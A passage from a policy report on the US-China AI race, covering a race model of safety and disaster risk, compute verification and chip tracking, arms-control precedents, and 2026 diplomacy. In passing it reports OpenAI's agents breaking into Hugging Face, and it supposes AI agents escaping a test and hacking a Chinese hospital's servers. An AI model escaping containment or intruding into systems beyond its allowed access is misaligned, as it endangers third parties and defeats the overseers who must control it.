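With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. At that level of enmity, both teams would prefer the leader to win with even more precautions, but the leader can't take them without tempting its rival to overtake. These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

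The formula gives some support to the American argument for staying ahead, because a bigger lead allows more safety if the leader uses it for that purpose. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called his country's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But the export controls that protect this lead may also increase enmity. If the lead rose from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

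#### What an enforced minimum would change

Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, so the following extension is this report's own. Suppose that someone enforces a minimum safety level of 0.5 on both teams, and that the lead is still 0.2. The leader can now hold a level of 0.7, because its rival would have to go below 0.5 to overtake it:

0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5

The rule limits how far the rival can cut safety, so the leader can use its whole lead for precautions and ends up well above the legal minimum.

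If the rule covers only the leader, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.3, and most of the gain disappears.

| Chance of disaster with a lead of 0.2 | Full enmity | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 80% | 60% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for both teams | 30% | 30% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the leader only | About 70% | About 70% |

With an enmity of 0.5, the one-sided rule is worse than no rule. This result is the strongest support for the common objection to a unilateral pause, but it holds only if the rival is close enough to overtake.

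#### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that teams may misjudge one another's capability, dislike some rivals more than others, and change course during the race. Their model also lets only the winner cause a disaster, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the real race was still under way. A reader in the online discussion *ai arms race* adds that teams have some incentive to make AI safe because it has to work in the real world. That incentive is stronger for faults that customers notice, such as an agent deleting their files, than for dangers that appear only in a much more capable system.

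A bigger problem is that the extension assumes an inspector can measure a safety level of 0.5. Existing tests can't do this reliably, so governments would probably have to limit something easier to measure, such as computing power.

Inspections could also do harm by revealing too much. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the paper's formulas give an average risk of 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and 67% if both teams know both. The risk is higher in the second case because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Inspectors should therefore try to confirm that a country is obeying the rule without showing its rivals how far its developers have got.

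### How one state could check another

Computing power is fairly easy to count because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and few companies can make them. Using the same H100 chip as before, at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a developer that wanted to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would need about 2,900 chips:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6 seconds) ≈ 2,900

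With cooling, each chip draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so the cluster would use about 4 megawatts and fit in an ordinary industrial building. A run a hundred times larger would need about 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts, roughly what 300,000 American homes use. Satellites would probably find the larger site but could easily miss the smaller one.

Governments could combine four kinds of check:

| Method | What exists | What is only a proposal | What it would miss |
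|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Export licences and manufacturers' sales records | An international register with regular location checks | Smuggled chips, and chips a country makes for itself |
| Monitoring data centres | Satellite images and electricity records | Devices attached to chips that record what they are doing | Small sites and, without the devices, the purpose of the computing |
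| Declarations and inspections | Companies' reports to their own regulators | Visits by foreign inspectors and protected interviews with staff | Sites that nobody declares |
| On-chip methods | Security features that confirm a chip's identity and firmware | Chips that report large training runs or stop working without a licence | Older chips, and chips that a government has tampered with |

#### Finding the chips

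A location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away.

But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Chinese companies can rent American chips in other countries' data centres, and on 16 November the US Commerce Department introduced new restrictions on this, AsiaOne reports. An international register would therefore also need the customer records of cloud companies.

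Export controls may gradually make chips harder to count. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few of the H200 chips they can buy under licence because China is trying to build its own, though he thinks it is many years behind. Trump has also acknowledged that China will develop its own chips if the United States refuses to supply them, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). An American manufacturer's sales records don't cover chips that a Chinese factory makes for Chinese customers, so counting those would require Beijing's cooperation.

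#### Finding out what they are doing

A data centre that trains a banned model can look much like one that runs existing models for customers. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a way to tell them apart. Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would later declare how it had trained the model, and inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to see whether the fingerprints matched. A false declaration would probably fail this check. But inspectors would need access to the training data, which developers guard closely, and small numerical differences between chips can prevent the fingerprints from matching.

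On-chip methods could automate some of this work, but a chip that reports to a foreign inspector looks a lot like a spying device. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed compulsory location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A design that both countries' engineers could inspect might reduce this suspicion.

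Brundage (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, concludes that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Their independence matters because a cheat would have to defeat all of them. If each approach had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

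1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%

A secret data centre full of unregistered chips could defeat several verification approaches at once, and detection might then depend on an employee willing to risk prison. Brundage says the technology needs significantly more research before states could confidently verify compliance.

Governments might not have to wait for all of that research. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) agree that many of the ideal technical methods aren't feasible yet, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. Inspections wouldn't require a new generation of chips, but a government would have to let foreigners into buildings that hold its companies' most valuable secrets and perhaps some of its military's work. Scher and Thiergart think strong verification is possible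 with enough political will, but so far no major power has offered this kind of access.

### A treaty that worked and a treaty that failed

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Each country declared its missiles and bases, and the other sent inspectors to count the missiles and watch them being destroyed. Inspectors also lived for years outside one missile factory in each country. The Soviet factory made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like a banned missile's, so the Americans installed an X-ray scanner at the exit to tell the two apart.

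The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow didn't acknowledge the military cause until 1992. Other countries later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets.

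Successful verification depended on whether inspectors could recognise what a treaty banned. They could count missiles, but a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, and a visitor might see nothing wrong. Politics mattered too. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused, though his willingness would have achieved much less if inspectors had had nothing to count.

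AI partly resembles both cases. Inspectors can count chips, so a limit on large clusters could work somewhat like the missile treaty. A rule about what a model may do is closer to the ban on biological weapons, because the same weights can be used for medicine or for poisoning people, and someone can copy them in minutes.

Verifying the missile treaty also required less certainty, because both countries kept thousands of other nuclear warheads and a few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between them. A government that believes one secret training run could decide the AI race will want near certainty that its rival isn't conducting one, which current methods can't provide. Agreements can also break down. The missile treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the two sides had agreed, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

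### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump told the UN in September that the United States rejects any global regulator of AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China agreed. But Xi said a few hours later that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

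China publicly supports international rules, but the rules it favours would mostly spread AI more widely, and it may not accept a limit on its own developers. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and promoted it to developing countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this partly as a criticism of American chip controls, which Xi wants Washington to loosen.

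#### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments began talking about AI before the September summit. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry later described a first dialogue on AI.

After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called it a dialogue on "Super Intelligence" and China's State Council called it one on AI.

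Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's servers. Chinese officials might suspect American intelligence. A quick message through the channel could explain what had happened and help to stop the attack before China retaliated. The message would require very little verification, because a government that causes an incident by accident usually has a reason to say so. But the American government could pass on only what the company had noticed and reported.

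The channel doesn't limit what anyone may build. In the race model, it might reduce enmity a little, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety. The plan to share testing methods could eventually do more, because two countries that test models in the same way could at least agree on what a limit meant. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

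#### The Shenzhen promise

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human must always take part in major military decisions involving AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI in general but no specific limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

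Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. Monitoring would be very difficult. An inspector can count missiles but can't tell by looking at one whether a person or a program will choose its target, and an army could change the software after the inspector left. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved each recommendation within two seconds would still satisfy the promise as Bessent described it.

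Trump also told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails for AI would be good but hadn't discussed what these would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the session of the AI dialogue planned for November, or whether the incident channel is working yet.

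Three days before the summit, the United States announced its new restrictions on renting chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that Washington seemed to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but his description fits what Bessent and Trump have said.

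The United States has more computing power than China, which would be a serious obstacle to agreeing on a limit. If both countries stopped at their current levels, China would stay behind. If they agreed on an equal ceiling and China caught up, the United States would lose the lead that its officials say keeps it safe. Each government would accept a limit only if it feared an uncontrolled race more than it disliked its position under the agreement.

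Other negotiations between the United States and China suggest that even modest agreements take time. Their defence officials held talks on crisis communication in early November and on unsafe encounters at sea later that month. Yet a memorandum on preventing military accidents has progressed slowly, partly because of disagreements within the US administration, according to *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026). The memorandum covers accidents that both militaries already know how to recognise. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

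### The EU's push after the midterms

The EU has called for global rules more openly than Washington or Beijing. In September António Costa, who chairs EU leaders' meetings, told the UN General Assembly that a few large companies could not be left to regulate AI, and that the UN should have a "central role" in setting standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had called for pacing frontier models a week earlier.

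The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections in November, which gave the EU some hope of a more willing partner. Voter surveys suggested that concern about AI and data centres contributed to their win. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU then renewed its push for a global pact. Von der Leyen said that working with Congress offered an opening but would take time. Virkkunen said the EU was raising the issue in the G7, the G20 and the UN.

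The G7 could bring American and European testing rules closer together, but China isn't a member. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so it is the better place to discuss a limit that would bind the main developers. But it has no inspectors, and its decisions have no legal force.

The election also changes less than the EU might hope. The president still negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve one only by a two-thirds majority. Congress could pass a domestic law on frontier models, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. A bipartisan law like the EU AI Act seems more achievable than a treaty. It would cover the developers of more than half of the world's notable models, but it would not bind China.

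The EU also wants to compete. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, its leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI at an informal meeting in Dublin, where they heard from the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the head of Mistral AI. Von der Leyen described plans to mobilise around €30 billion for seven "AI Gigafactories" and cited an estimate that Europe needs at least €500 billion of investment for "tech sovereignty". In the race model, adding a third equally matched team raises the average risk from 67% to 75% when enmity is full and every team knows the others' capabilities. European developers are well behind, so for now they probably put little extra pressure on the leading developers. EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027.
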